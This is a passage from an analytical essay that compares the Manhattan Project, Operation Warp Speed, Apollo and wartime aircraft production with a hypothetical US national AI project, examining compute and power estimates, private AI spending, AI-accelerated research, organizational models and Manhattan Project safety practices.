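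Operation Warp Speed chose its routes more deliberately. Perna (2021), the general who helped lead the operation, told the Senate that the team had sought two candidates for each of four vaccine platforms, which are general methods for making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new germ. Spreading the money protected the operation if some candidates proved unsafe or ineffective, or ran into manufacturing problems or delays. Six of the eight planned vaccines went ahead.

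If each vaccine had a 30% chance, the formula gives an 88% chance that at least one of the six would succeed, but their chances were not independent. All six trained the immune system to recognize the same spike protein on the virus, so they might all have failed if that had been the wrong target. The first two to succeed, from Pfizer and Moderna, used messenger RNA, a technology no approved vaccine had used before. Four of the six eventually received US authorization, one of them not until 2022, so 30% looks pessimistic in hindsight, though it would have seemed reasonable at the time. When the operation began, no vaccine against a new pathogen had gone from discovery to approval in under four years, according to BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed's successes, limitations and lessons* (2021).

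Rival AI companies already pursue several routes in parallel, but most build their models on the same basic design, the transformer, and depend on chips from the same few factories. A national project that pooled all their computing power could attempt a larger training run, but it would lose some of the protection against failure that separate attempts provide. Whether that is a good trade depends mainly on how sure officials are that the largest run is the right one.

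### Paying before the result

The case for at-risk production comes down to comparing a possible waste of money with a possible saving of time. Let p be the chance that the product works, C the cost of goods that become worthless if it fails, t the number of months saved if it works, and V the value of having the product one month sooner. Starting early gains ptV on average and loses (1 − p)C. The gain is larger when:

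V > (1 − p)C / (pt)

The cost C counts only if the product fails, because a buyer whose product works would have needed the goods anyway. For p = 0.3, C = $1 billion and t = 4 months, the break-even is 0.7 × $1 billion / (0.3 × 4), or about $0.58 billion a month. The break-even depends heavily on p, as the table shows for the same C and t.

| Chance that one product works (p) | Chance that at least one of six independent products works | Break-even value of a month, for one product |
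|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | $2.25 billion |
| 0.3 | 88% | $0.58 billion |
| 0.5 | 98% | $0.25 billion |
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | $0.03 billion |

Vaccines passed this test easily. The American economy produced about $1.75 trillion a month in 2020, so a vaccine that raised output by 1% would have been worth about $17.5 billion a month, before counting the lives saved. Even using both methods together was cheap by comparison. If the government spends $1 billion on each of six vaccines and needs only one, it wastes about $5.1 billion on average, which raises the break-even to about $1.45 billion a month.

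Companies made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, according to the 2020 news assessment *Operation Warp Speed pledged to do the impossible*. The contracts divided the risk differently. Pfizer would be paid only for doses it delivered after authorization, so it carried most of the manufacturing risk. In July 2020, the federal government committed $1.6 billion to Novavax to develop and manufacture its vaccine, which was not authorized until two years later.

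The companies might not have taken all these risks without public money. Lurie, Saville and colleagues, in *Developing Covid-19 Vaccines at Pandemic Speed* (March 2020), doubted that the market would support several vaccines if the world needed relatively few doses. Starting production before trials finish makes the first doses available sooner, but it doesn't increase the rate at which a factory can make them, which helps explain why doses were still so scarce in January 2021.

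AI companies already order chips and buildings long before they know how good the resulting model will be, so a government would gain less by introducing the practice than it did with vaccines. The companies also risk less waste, because chips bought for a disappointing model can run another one, while failed vaccine doses have to be thrown away. But a vaccine can sit safely in a warehouse until its trial ends, whereas someone could steal a finished AI model, or its developer could start using it internally, before testing is over. The formula leaves out these risks.

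### Factories ahead of the design

The bomb project took at-risk production further than the vaccine makers did by building plants before engineers had finished designing them. In November 1942 its leaders decided to build full-scale plants for the three surviving methods without the usual pilot plants. Workers broke ground for the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge on 18 February 1943, but engineers did not settle its design until 17 March. That autumn the tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut down the first unit on 15 December. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

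A pilot plant might have exposed the dirty oil much more cheaply, but building and running one would also have taken months, and nobody can say whether it would have taken more than four. The overall schedule held up surprisingly well. In December 1942, before construction of the main plants had begun, Bush reported a "good chance" that bomb production would begin by the middle of 1945, and the first test took place on 16 July of that year.

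The B-29 bomber was a similar gamble. The Air Corps asked Boeing for a long-range bomber in February 1940. A history blog's *The Battle of Kansas Saves the B-29* (2010) dates the first production order, for 250 planes, to 6 September 1941. The prototype first flew just over a year later, on 21 September 1942. By then the Air Corps had ordered more than 1,500, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The early orders allowed companies to prepare factories in four states while Boeing was still developing the plane.

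Trouble began when the factories started delivering B-29s. Workers corrected faults on the production line as they found them, but it was hard to make the same corrections at the other plants, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-29's Battle of Kansas*. New bombers went directly to modification centres, which had so little hangar space that mechanics worked outdoors in all weathers. On 9 March 1944 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, arrived in Salina, Kansas, asked how many bombers could leave for India the next day, and was told that none could, according to the Kansas Historical Society's *The Battle of Kansas*.

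Arnold sent senior officers and more than 600 contractors and subcontractors to Kansas to find missing parts and finish the planes. About 150 B-29s left for Asia between late March and late April, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *A Case Study in Modernization*. If the Air Corps had waited for the first flight before ordering, the factories would probably have started about a year later. Ordering early looks worthwhile when weighed against a few months of chaos, but the plane's defects also killed crews.

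### Testing the whole Moon rocket

NASA originally planned to test the Saturn V, the rocket that would carry Apollo to the Moon, one stage at a time. The first flights would have a working first stage with water as ballast above it, and engineers would add a working second stage only after the first had flown successfully. George Mueller, the agency's new head of human spaceflight, abandoned that plan in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963). He wanted the first Saturn V to fly with all three stages working and a complete spacecraft on top, an idea he brought from the Air Force's Minuteman missile program.

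The plan to test all the rocket's stages together alarmed the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and his team, who had learned to change one thing at a time. In his chapter of *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, von Braun recalls the argument that won them over. Liquid hydrogen takes up far more room than water, so a rocket carrying water ballast in place of hydrogen would be much shorter than the real one and would behave differently in the air. Engineers could fill full-size tanks with hydrogen to get the shape right, but then they might as well burn it and test the upper stages too.

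Testing a whole rocket at once lowers the chance of success, whereas pursuing parallel routes raises it, because every part of the rocket has to work. If each of three stages has an 80% chance of working the first time, the chance that all three work is about half (0.8^3 = 0.51). A failure in a lower stage also destroys the stages above it before engineers learn much about them. Mueller accepted a lower chance of success on each flight because the program would need far fewer flights.

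The first Saturn V flew successfully on 9 November 1967, ten months behind Mueller's schedule. The second, on 4 April 1968, shook badly, lost two second-stage engines and failed to restart its third stage, according to NASA. Mueller had originally called for two successful flights before one with a crew, but NASA found the causes of these problems, tested the repairs on the ground by August and put three astronauts on the next Saturn V that December.

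Von Braun thought the Moon landing could not have happened as early as 1969 without Mueller's decision, and his judgement deserves extra weight because he had doubted the idea at first. The landing came on the sixth flight, whereas under the old plan it might have come on about the seventeenth. With a launch every two months, the eleven flights saved would amount to 22 months, although NASA might have skipped some of them anyway.

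### What made aircraft plants faster

Early orders gave aircraft plants more to build, and many economists have thought that building more itself made the plants more efficient. The classic evidence is the learning curve, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described in 1936. In its usual form, the labour needed for each plane falls by about 20% each time the total number built doubles. The Nth plane then needs N^−0.32 times as many hours as the first, so the hundredth needs about 23% as many. On this view, a government can make a product cheaper and faster to build simply by ordering a lot of it.

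The military sent orders to plants it expected to deliver. Ilzetzki found that the plants with the largest total output by May 1945 were already more productive 16 months earlier. Some of the apparent learning may therefore reflect better plants getting more orders.

Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy to separate the two. Britain needed fighters in 1940 and 1941, the United States wanted bombers after Pearl Harbor, and transport planes became more important as the armies advanced. When national bomber output rose, a bomber plant usually received more orders for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency. He therefore predicted each plant's orders from the output of all other plants making the same broad type of plane. He then compared productivity changes across plants, allowing for lasting differences between them and for industry-wide trends.

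The data came from monthly reports manufacturers had to file with the Army Air Forces. They cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, and record how many hours of labour went into the last plane delivered each month, including subcontracted work. They also record shifts and floor space, so Ilzetzki could check whether a plant had become more productive or was just using its buildings for longer hours.

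An extra 1% of demand raised the number of planes built per hour of work by about 0.5% a year later, according to Ilzetzki's 2024 appendix, with an error range of roughly 0.25% to 0.76%. His 2023 working paper had put the gain at about a third of a percent. The result depends heavily on the method, since a simple comparison of plants with more and fewer orders shows almost no gain. It therefore relies on the assumption that strategy, not expected productivity, drove the choice between bombers and fighters, which the planning documents he quotes support.

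The gain was much larger in plants that were already busy. Plants that had used their buildings and machines for more hours at the start of the war gained about 0.52%, and the others gained about 0.28%. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with spare capacity could meet a new order by adding a shift, but a plant near its limit had to find a better way to work. The busy plants were more likely to adopt production lines, and they also sent more work to other factories and kept absenteeism down. Ilzetzki does not reject the learning curve altogether, because current orders and accumulated experience rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

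Other studies also suggest that large orders only partly explain the fall in costs. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) examined a much wider range of American war products and attributed about half of the fall to production experience and half to technical progress that would have happened anyway. The gains did not extend to manufacturing as a whole. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, the economic historian Alexander Field calculates that manufacturing productivity fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944. A mobilization can make the favoured industry more efficient while the rest of the economy becomes less so.

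The aircraft gains may be a poor guide to AI hardware. Even at their wartime peak, in late 1942, typical aircraft plants used only about 52% of the capacity they would have had if fully staffed day and night. They had also only begun to adopt methods carmakers had used for decades. Advanced chip factories already run around the clock with highly automated equipment, so they probably have fewer easy improvements left.

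### What could not be shortened

Some steps took a long time no matter how much the government spent. Groves told Du Pont to start designing and building the plutonium plant on 1 December 1942, the day before Fermi's experimental pile in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction. Du Pont could hardly have started sooner. But Fermi's pile had run at half a watt, and the Hanford reactors needed to produce about 250 million watts. The first reactor started up on 26 September 1944, almost 22 months after the Chicago experiment. The uranium then had to spend weeks in the reactor and more weeks cooling before chemists could extract the plutonium. Building more reactors would not have produced the first batch much sooner.

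Vaccine trials had to wait for people to catch the virus. Suppose a trial gives a vaccine to 15,000 people and a placebo to another 15,000, and 0.3% of unprotected people fall ill each month. The placebo group would have 45 cases a month and, if the vaccine prevents 90% of illness, the vaccinated group would have four or five. The trial would reach 150 cases in about three months. If people fell ill at half that rate, it would take about six. A sponsor can save time by enrolling more people or choosing places with worse outbreaks, but can't control how fast the disease spreads.

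Pfizer's main trial began on 27 July 2020 and had its first results on 9 November, as infections were surging in the United States. Those 105 days were half of the 210 between the launch of Operation Warp Speed and the first authorization. Factories could fill vials throughout that time, but spending more on manufacturing could not have shown whether the vaccine worked.

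## How far a national project could speed up AI

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could finish a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of schedule. Technology companies have since begun spending far more than that project would have cost. A government that started now would gain little by adding money and would contribute mainly by deciding who uses the chips.

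### The estimate step by step

Berg and Ho first worked out how much compute the money could buy. NASA's peak share of GDP, 0.8%, would be about $244 billion a year today. They supposed that a project spent this much for three years, with 80% of it going on hardware. Nvidia's H100, then a standard AI chip, performed about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar it cost, and they expected newer chips to improve on this by 30% a year. Three years of purchases would provide:

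0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) × 2.2 × 10^10 = 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second

Chips rarely reach their rated speed in training, so Berg and Ho assumed 40% of it. They then doubled the result, because chips can work twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives:

1.7 × 10^22 × 0.4 × 2 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

That is about 5,700 times the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

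Their second method started from the chips Nvidia was likely to sell. Berg and Ho added projected purchases of about $230 billion a year to the $99 billion of training hardware already in the United States. By the end of 2027 the country would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, counting each faster chip as several. Berg and Ho calculated that these could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. The first method's assumptions about speed would give about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, close to their headline figure.

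The second method adds no money, since it only projects what companies would have spent anyway. Nearly all of the gain comes from putting the chips together. If training compute grew fourfold a year, as Berg and Ho assumed in their comparison, the largest ordinary run at the end of 2027 would use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the project's. They calculated that pooling would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five, equal to about a year of growth. The remaining factor of two would have to come from giving one run a larger share of the chips than companies usually do.

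The two-year lead also depends on how fast private training runs grow. Epoch AI now estimates that they have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest private run at the end of 2027 would use about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, and the project would be only about a year ahead.

### The power figure

Berg and Ho estimated that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City uses on average. This looks too low. By their own figures, a server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Adding 10% for cooling and other overheads gives about 1,400 watts, so 27 million actual H100s would need about 38 GW. To run on 7.4 GW, the project's chips would have to do roughly five times as much work per watt as an H100.

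Berg and Ho expected energy efficiency to improve by 40% a year, which would about double it in two years and less than triple it in three. The rest of the gap seems to come from their 40% utilization, which they list among their assumptions about power: 38 GW × 0.4 ÷ 2 is 7.6 GW, very near their figure. But a chip working at 40% of its rated speed draws more than 40% of its rated power, because moving data and waiting for other chips also use electricity. Epoch AI finds that AI data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average.

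Without that reduction, chips twice as efficient as the H100 would need about 19 GW. An estimate based on the hardware in use is similar. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts that hardware's power use at over 10 GW in January 2026, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, 27 million H100 equivalents would need at least 18 GW.

The higher figure of 18 GW makes a single giant site much harder to build. Berg and Ho suggested expanding the site at Abilene, Texas, using about 2% of Texas's generating capacity, or the one at Homer City, Pennsylvania, using about 6% of Pennsylvania's. At 18 GW, those shares would rise to about 9% and 28%. The largest AI data centre in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had a power capacity of only about 1 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers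 ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

Power would be much less of a problem for a project spread over many sites. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, a few of them abroad, have a combined power capacity of about 20 GW, including cooling. That is already enough for a run of this size, but engineers would have to make distant sites work together as one machine.

### What companies now spend

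As of summer 2026, Amazon planned to spend $220 billion that year on buildings and equipment, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. Fortune put Microsoft's plan at about $170 billion. The four plans total about $740 billion, or some 2.4% of American GDP, twice the combined peak shares of the Manhattan Project and NASA. This overstates AI's share, because the companies spend the money worldwide and some of it goes to warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and other things. The total is also well below wartime aircraft production, which peaked at 10% of pre-war GDP.

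The plans had risen by about $90 billion since February, when Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) added up the same four companies' forecasts. That increase is almost three-quarters of Berg and Ho's figure for the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak year. But some of it bought no extra computing power. Amazon raised its budget by $20 billion, citing the rising cost of memory. If a government added another $100 billion to this market, part of the effect would also be higher prices.

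Private funding is also limited. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to cover the difference. If investors lost confidence, government loans could keep construction going, which may matter more than extra government purchases while private investment is strong.

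American companies seem likely to own the computing power the project needed about a year before it was supposed to finish. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026 (The Decoder). Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), and 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). If that growth continues and the American share holds, the country will end 2026 with about 28 million H100 equivalents, slightly more than the project needed. These figures count chips sold, some of which may still be in boxes or already worn out.

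| | Berg and Ho's project (2025) | Late 2026, without a project |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $244 billion | about $740 billion by four companies, worldwide and not only on AI |
| Share of US GDP | 0.8% | about 2.4% |
| H100 equivalents in the US | 27 million by the end of 2027 | about 28 million by the end of 2026, if growth continued |
| Power for 27 million | 7.4 GW | at least 18 GW |
| Who controls the chips | one project | rival companies |

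If a copy of Berg and Ho's project began in January 2027, it would end in December 2029. With two more years of improvement in chips, their first formula gives about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. If private runs kept growing four- or fivefold a year, they would reach that size between the end of 2028 and the summer of 2029, slightly before the state project, which would have cost $732 billion.

### What a state could still add

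Pooling chips is the one large gain that companies can't achieve by spending more. Five companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a pool would involve few owners. A full pool would provide about a year's growth in training compute. If the government pooled only half of the chips, the largest project would have 2 to 2.5 times its present compute, equal to about six or seven months of growth.

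*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for the output of AI models is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A project that took half the country's chips for 100 days would therefore take them from paying customers, including businesses and hospitals that have come to rely on AI. In 1942 the government could stop the production of private cars without stopping the rest of the economy, but the effects of stopping half of all AI services would be harder to contain because so many other industries use them.

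China would gain less from pooling because it has far less compute. About 10% of the computing power added since 2022 went there, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Berg and Ho's multiplier implies that the largest American project holds between a fifth and a quarter of the country's compute. If so, all of China's chips together would provide somewhat less compute than that one project. According to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026), one of China's largest sites has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A Chinese national project could catch up with the leading American company's compute, but it could not easily catch up with a pooled American project.

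A government could also speed up power supply and construction. Berg and Ho cite earlier research by Epoch AI that power plants above 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months, when 16 months would have been impressive. Faster permits for power lines and plants are therefore likely to save more time than putting up buildings faster. Washington has already started to speed up federal permits with an order of July 2025, listed on the White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.

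Local opposition may be harder to remove. In a Gallup poll of March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026). The same site's incomplete list has eight projects that residents or courts contested, blocked or stopped, compared with 96 large sites operating or under construction. So far the opposition seems to have delayed or moved individual projects more than it has slowed the industry. Building on federal land would help, as it did for the four sites that the Energy Department chose in 2025.

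Priority for chips would give the project first access to new models such as Nvidia's Rubin, which Epoch AI reports has only recently started shipping, but it would not raise total output for some time. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. With supply growing this steadily, getting the first chips would put a buyer a few months ahead and delay everyone else by about as long.

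Better security would protect a lead more than it would speed up the work. If Chinese spies can copy a model soon after it is finished, an extra year of compute gives the United States only a short advantage. But clearances and closed sites would slow hiring and keep out many of the foreign researchers AI companies depend on.

Sharing research could help more than any of this except pooling, though nobody outside the companies can measure how much. Each laboratory keeps its methods secret, so rivals probably repeat many of each other's failed experiments. Before METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. If Anthropic is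 right that its secrets would have that effect, merging several companies' methods would make the combined project faster on its first day.

### Delays that remain

Even with more chips, engineers would still have to test their methods at smaller sizes before a large training run, because a fault that does little harm on a thousand chips can ruin months of work on a million. Berg and Ho suggest that such tests are part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and required far more human effort than the company expected.

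The largest training run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though companies may have done larger ones without disclosing the figures. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 400 times as large. If engineers increased the size about tenfold at a time and trained for 100 days at each step, they would need three runs and 300 days, even if nothing failed. They could save time by shortening the early runs or overlapping some of them, as Mueller did with the stages of the Saturn V, but they would be more likely to waste the final run.

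A war over Taiwan would cut off most new chips but leave the United States with those it already had. Pooling those chips would then be almost the only way to make the largest training runs bigger, and it could be done only once. A fourfold or fivefold increase would replace about a year of normal growth, after which training compute could barely grow until new factories opened. Berg and Ho's estimate doesn't cover this case, because they assumed that Nvidia could keep delivering chips.

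### When AI does part of the research

The estimate measures progress by the size of the largest training run, which was a reasonable shortcut in 2025. Software improvements matter too, and in November 2026 METR found that AI was speeding them up. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

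The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

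Outsiders have to trust METR for much of this because of the redactions. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had modelled the question closely, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Since the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely, forecasts of the next step should have wide error bars in both directions.

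In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of overall progress requires much more than doubling the work of researchers. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up software threefold takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that the required increase in labour is roughly tenfold today, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

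Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees about the cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Pooled compute would be valuable to a national project on either account, because chips run both the experiments and the AI systems that help with research.

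These findings change Berg and Ho's estimate in two opposite ways. Suppose that compute and software each supplied half of past progress, which fits the upper end of Cotra's range. A year's extra growth in training compute, about what pooling provides, was then worth six months of overall progress at the old pace. At twice that pace, Anthropic would make the same progress in three months without the pooled compute. Pooling compute for one enormous training run would therefore save half as much time now as it would have in 2025.

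A national project could speed up AI much more if it used the chips for research. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With 4.5 times as much research compute and the same labour, software would improve about twice as fast (4.5^0.45 ≈ 2). Training compute would still grow at its old rate, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast as it is now, and a year of the project would achieve what would otherwise take about 21 months.

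That nine-month gain is a rough estimate. It would shrink as the easier ideas ran out, and grow if the project used some of its chips to run more AI systems as researchers. It also assumes that 4.5 times as much hardware would reach people able to use it well. Still, the estimate suggests that a forecaster who looks only at the largest training run may miss most of what a national project could do, because a pool of chips could speed up the research behind the next record-breaking model without ever being used to train one.

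Good judgement may be the scarcer resource. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on work related to AI research. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people still have to choose the research directions, a state can't get ten times as many good choices by spending more money. It could stop the best researchers from working separately and in secret on the same problem, but it could lose some who don't want to work for a government.

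The acceleration also leaves less time for a national project to make a difference. Cotra warns that, if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The Manhattan Project went almost a year before a general took charge. If a state took that long to organize an AI project, companies might already have done the work it was meant to speed up. If the acceleration fades instead, a late start would matter much less.

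### Three ways to organize it

The historical cases offer three models, which differ mainly in who decides what the chips are for.

| Model | What it would mean for AI | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project: government-owned work | The state controls the chips and directs one merged research team | Largest, after a disruptive start |
| Apollo: government-directed contractors | A civilian agency sets goals and companies carry them out | Moderate, and more varied research |
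| Operation Warp Speed: purchase guarantees | Companies stay independent and the state pays for agreed results | Small, unless the state buys a large block of computing time |

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is the most prominent body to have called for a Manhattan-style program, although the contracts it proposed in 2024 would have left companies as owners. Full government control would make pooling and shared research easiest. It would also put the country's AI effort under one set of decisions, which works well when a project's leaders know what to build. Groves could put three methods of making bomb material under one command because all three led to the same product, whereas AI has no agreed end point.

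Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo program as a model. Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that a secret military project would put power in few hands, make the public distrust AI and provoke a race to build power plants and data centres, something China is very good at. They propose an open, civilian program that would also fund technical approaches outside the companies' current focus. Funding those approaches could be an advantage over a merged project if the usual design of AI models stopped improving.

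Chessen and Martell's program resembles Apollo more in its openness than in its purpose. Kennedy gave NASA one goal and a date, whereas their plan has seven objectives, including education, better public services, energy and diplomacy with China. In this respect it is closer to the disappointing energy research of the 1970s. The plan might spread the benefits of AI widely, which is what they mainly want, but there is little reason to expect it to produce the most advanced models much sooner.

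The economist Sebastien Laye argues for a third model in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). He cites a workshop at which forecasters and policy experts were sceptical that the state could manage AI research directly. He wants the government to define a target, coordinate computing power and protect AI companies from spies. The target would be an AI system that compresses ten years of progress in AI research into one. In July 2025 he was certain that the right effort could produce such a system within a year. No such effort took place. Fifteen months later, METR estimated that progress was twice as fast as before, far short of ten times.

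A purchase guarantee works best when the buyer can tell whether the seller has delivered what was promised. In 2020, a trial of tens of thousands of people showed whether a vaccine prevented illness. Even with exceptional access to Anthropic, METR produced estimates that ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a company and the government could easily disagree about whether the company had earned a payment. The guarantee would also add little demand, because AI companies already have more customers than they can serve.

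The state could buy computing time instead of a finished model. According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle data center cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, which works out to $50,000 per H100 equivalent. If owners write off that cost over four years, 100 days of computing on 27 million H100 equivalents would cost about $92 billion, plus a few billion dollars for electricity. This is less than the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today, and the companies would keep their hardware. The real price would probably be much higher, because the companies would want compensation for turning away so many customers at once.

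## Safety review inside the project: the Manhattan Project and AI companies

Whoever organized a national AI project would have to decide who checks its safety. In the Manhattan Project, the people racing to finish the work mostly checked their own. State labour inspectors and insurance companies normally examined American factories, but the Army kept most of them out to protect the secret, according to the Manhattan District's *Safety Program* (1947), part of the project's internal history. The project built up its own safety staff instead, which peaked at 72 government employees in June 1944. These staff could only advise, and the officers in charge of construction and production had the final say.

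### The accident record

The project's workers had ordinary accidents less often than workers in private industry. The Nuclear Museum's *Safety* (2014) reports 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries over about 548 million hours of work from January 1943 to June 1945. The Manhattan District put its injury rates 62% below those of comparable private industry, and estimated that another 94 people would have died at the national average rates. The size of the project's advantage depends on the comparison used. The table gives disabling injuries per million hours worked in 1944.

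| Work | Manhattan Project | Other military work | Private industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 6.5 | 10.5 (Corps of Engineers) | 27.7 |
| Running plants | 8.1 | 6.5 (Ordnance Department) | 18.4 (all manufacturing), 10.2 (chemicals) |

Compared with chemical plants, which did the most similar work, the bomb project's advantage shrinks to about a fifth, and the Army's own ordnance plants did better than the project. The figures also leave out Los Alamos, where staff handled explosives and finished plutonium. They count only injuries that killed or disabled someone or kept them off work the next day, so they omit cancers that appeared twenty years later.

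Even so, the record is good evidence that working quickly doesn't have to cause more ordinary accidents, partly because preventing them often saved time. At the gaseous diffusion plant, for example, a crew was cleaning dust from overhead beams without lifelines. After the contractor supplied safety belts and lines, the crew worked so much faster that half as many people could do the job.

### Du Pont's margin

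Du Pont, which built the plutonium plants and had made explosives for more than a century, wanted the reactors far from any city. The original plan put them at Oak Ridge, about 20 miles from Knoxville, but Groves and the company decided in December 1942 that this was too close, because an accident could spread radioactive material over the city. The search for a remote site led to Hanford.

The company also wanted spare capacity. Physicists in Chicago had designed a reactor with 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel, arranged roughly in a circle. Du Pont's engineers added another 504, or 34% more, in the corners of the square graphite block. They did this partly on the advice of the physicist John Wheeler, who worried that some product of fission might absorb neutrons. Several of the Chicago physicists thought the company's caution was taking time the country didn't have. Smyth wrote in 1945 that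 the project had to investigate every possible cause of failure at the plant, however unlikely, and that much of this work would never be used.

The extra tubes rescued the plant within days. The first Hanford reactor started up in late September 1944, ran for some hours, lost power and shut down, then recovered by itself the next day. Fermi and Wheeler worked out why from the timing. Fission produces iodine-135, half of which decays in about 6.6 hours into xenon-135. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons more strongly than any other substance known at the time, so the chain reaction stopped as the xenon built up. Half of the xenon then decays in about nine hours, which let the reactor restart. Smaller reactors had run at too little power for anyone to notice the effect.

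Du Pont's engineers loaded more uranium so that the reactor would produce enough neutrons to overcome the xenon. They could do this because the reactor already had the extra tubes, and it reached full power by February 1945. It could not have reached full power with only 1,500 tubes, and rebuilding it would probably have delayed the plutonium bomb beyond the summer of 1945.

The emergency arrangements were similarly cautious. If the safety rods failed to drop into the reactor, operators could flood it with a boron solution, which the Nuclear Museum says would probably have disabled it permanently. Du Pont's engineering standards count as a safeguard that survived, because the company insisted on them even though they took extra time and materials. Du Pont could insist because the government needed it and had no comparable contractor ready to take the job with a smaller safety margin.

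### Would the bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested to a small group of physicists that a fission bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing heat that would fuse more of them until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory. But according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and said forty years later that he "didn't believe it from the first minute".

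Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report known as LA-602. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot gas loses it. The main loss is radiation from electrons, which give off light as they swerve past nuclei. The physicists therefore calculated a safety factor for each temperature:

safety factor = energy lost to radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion

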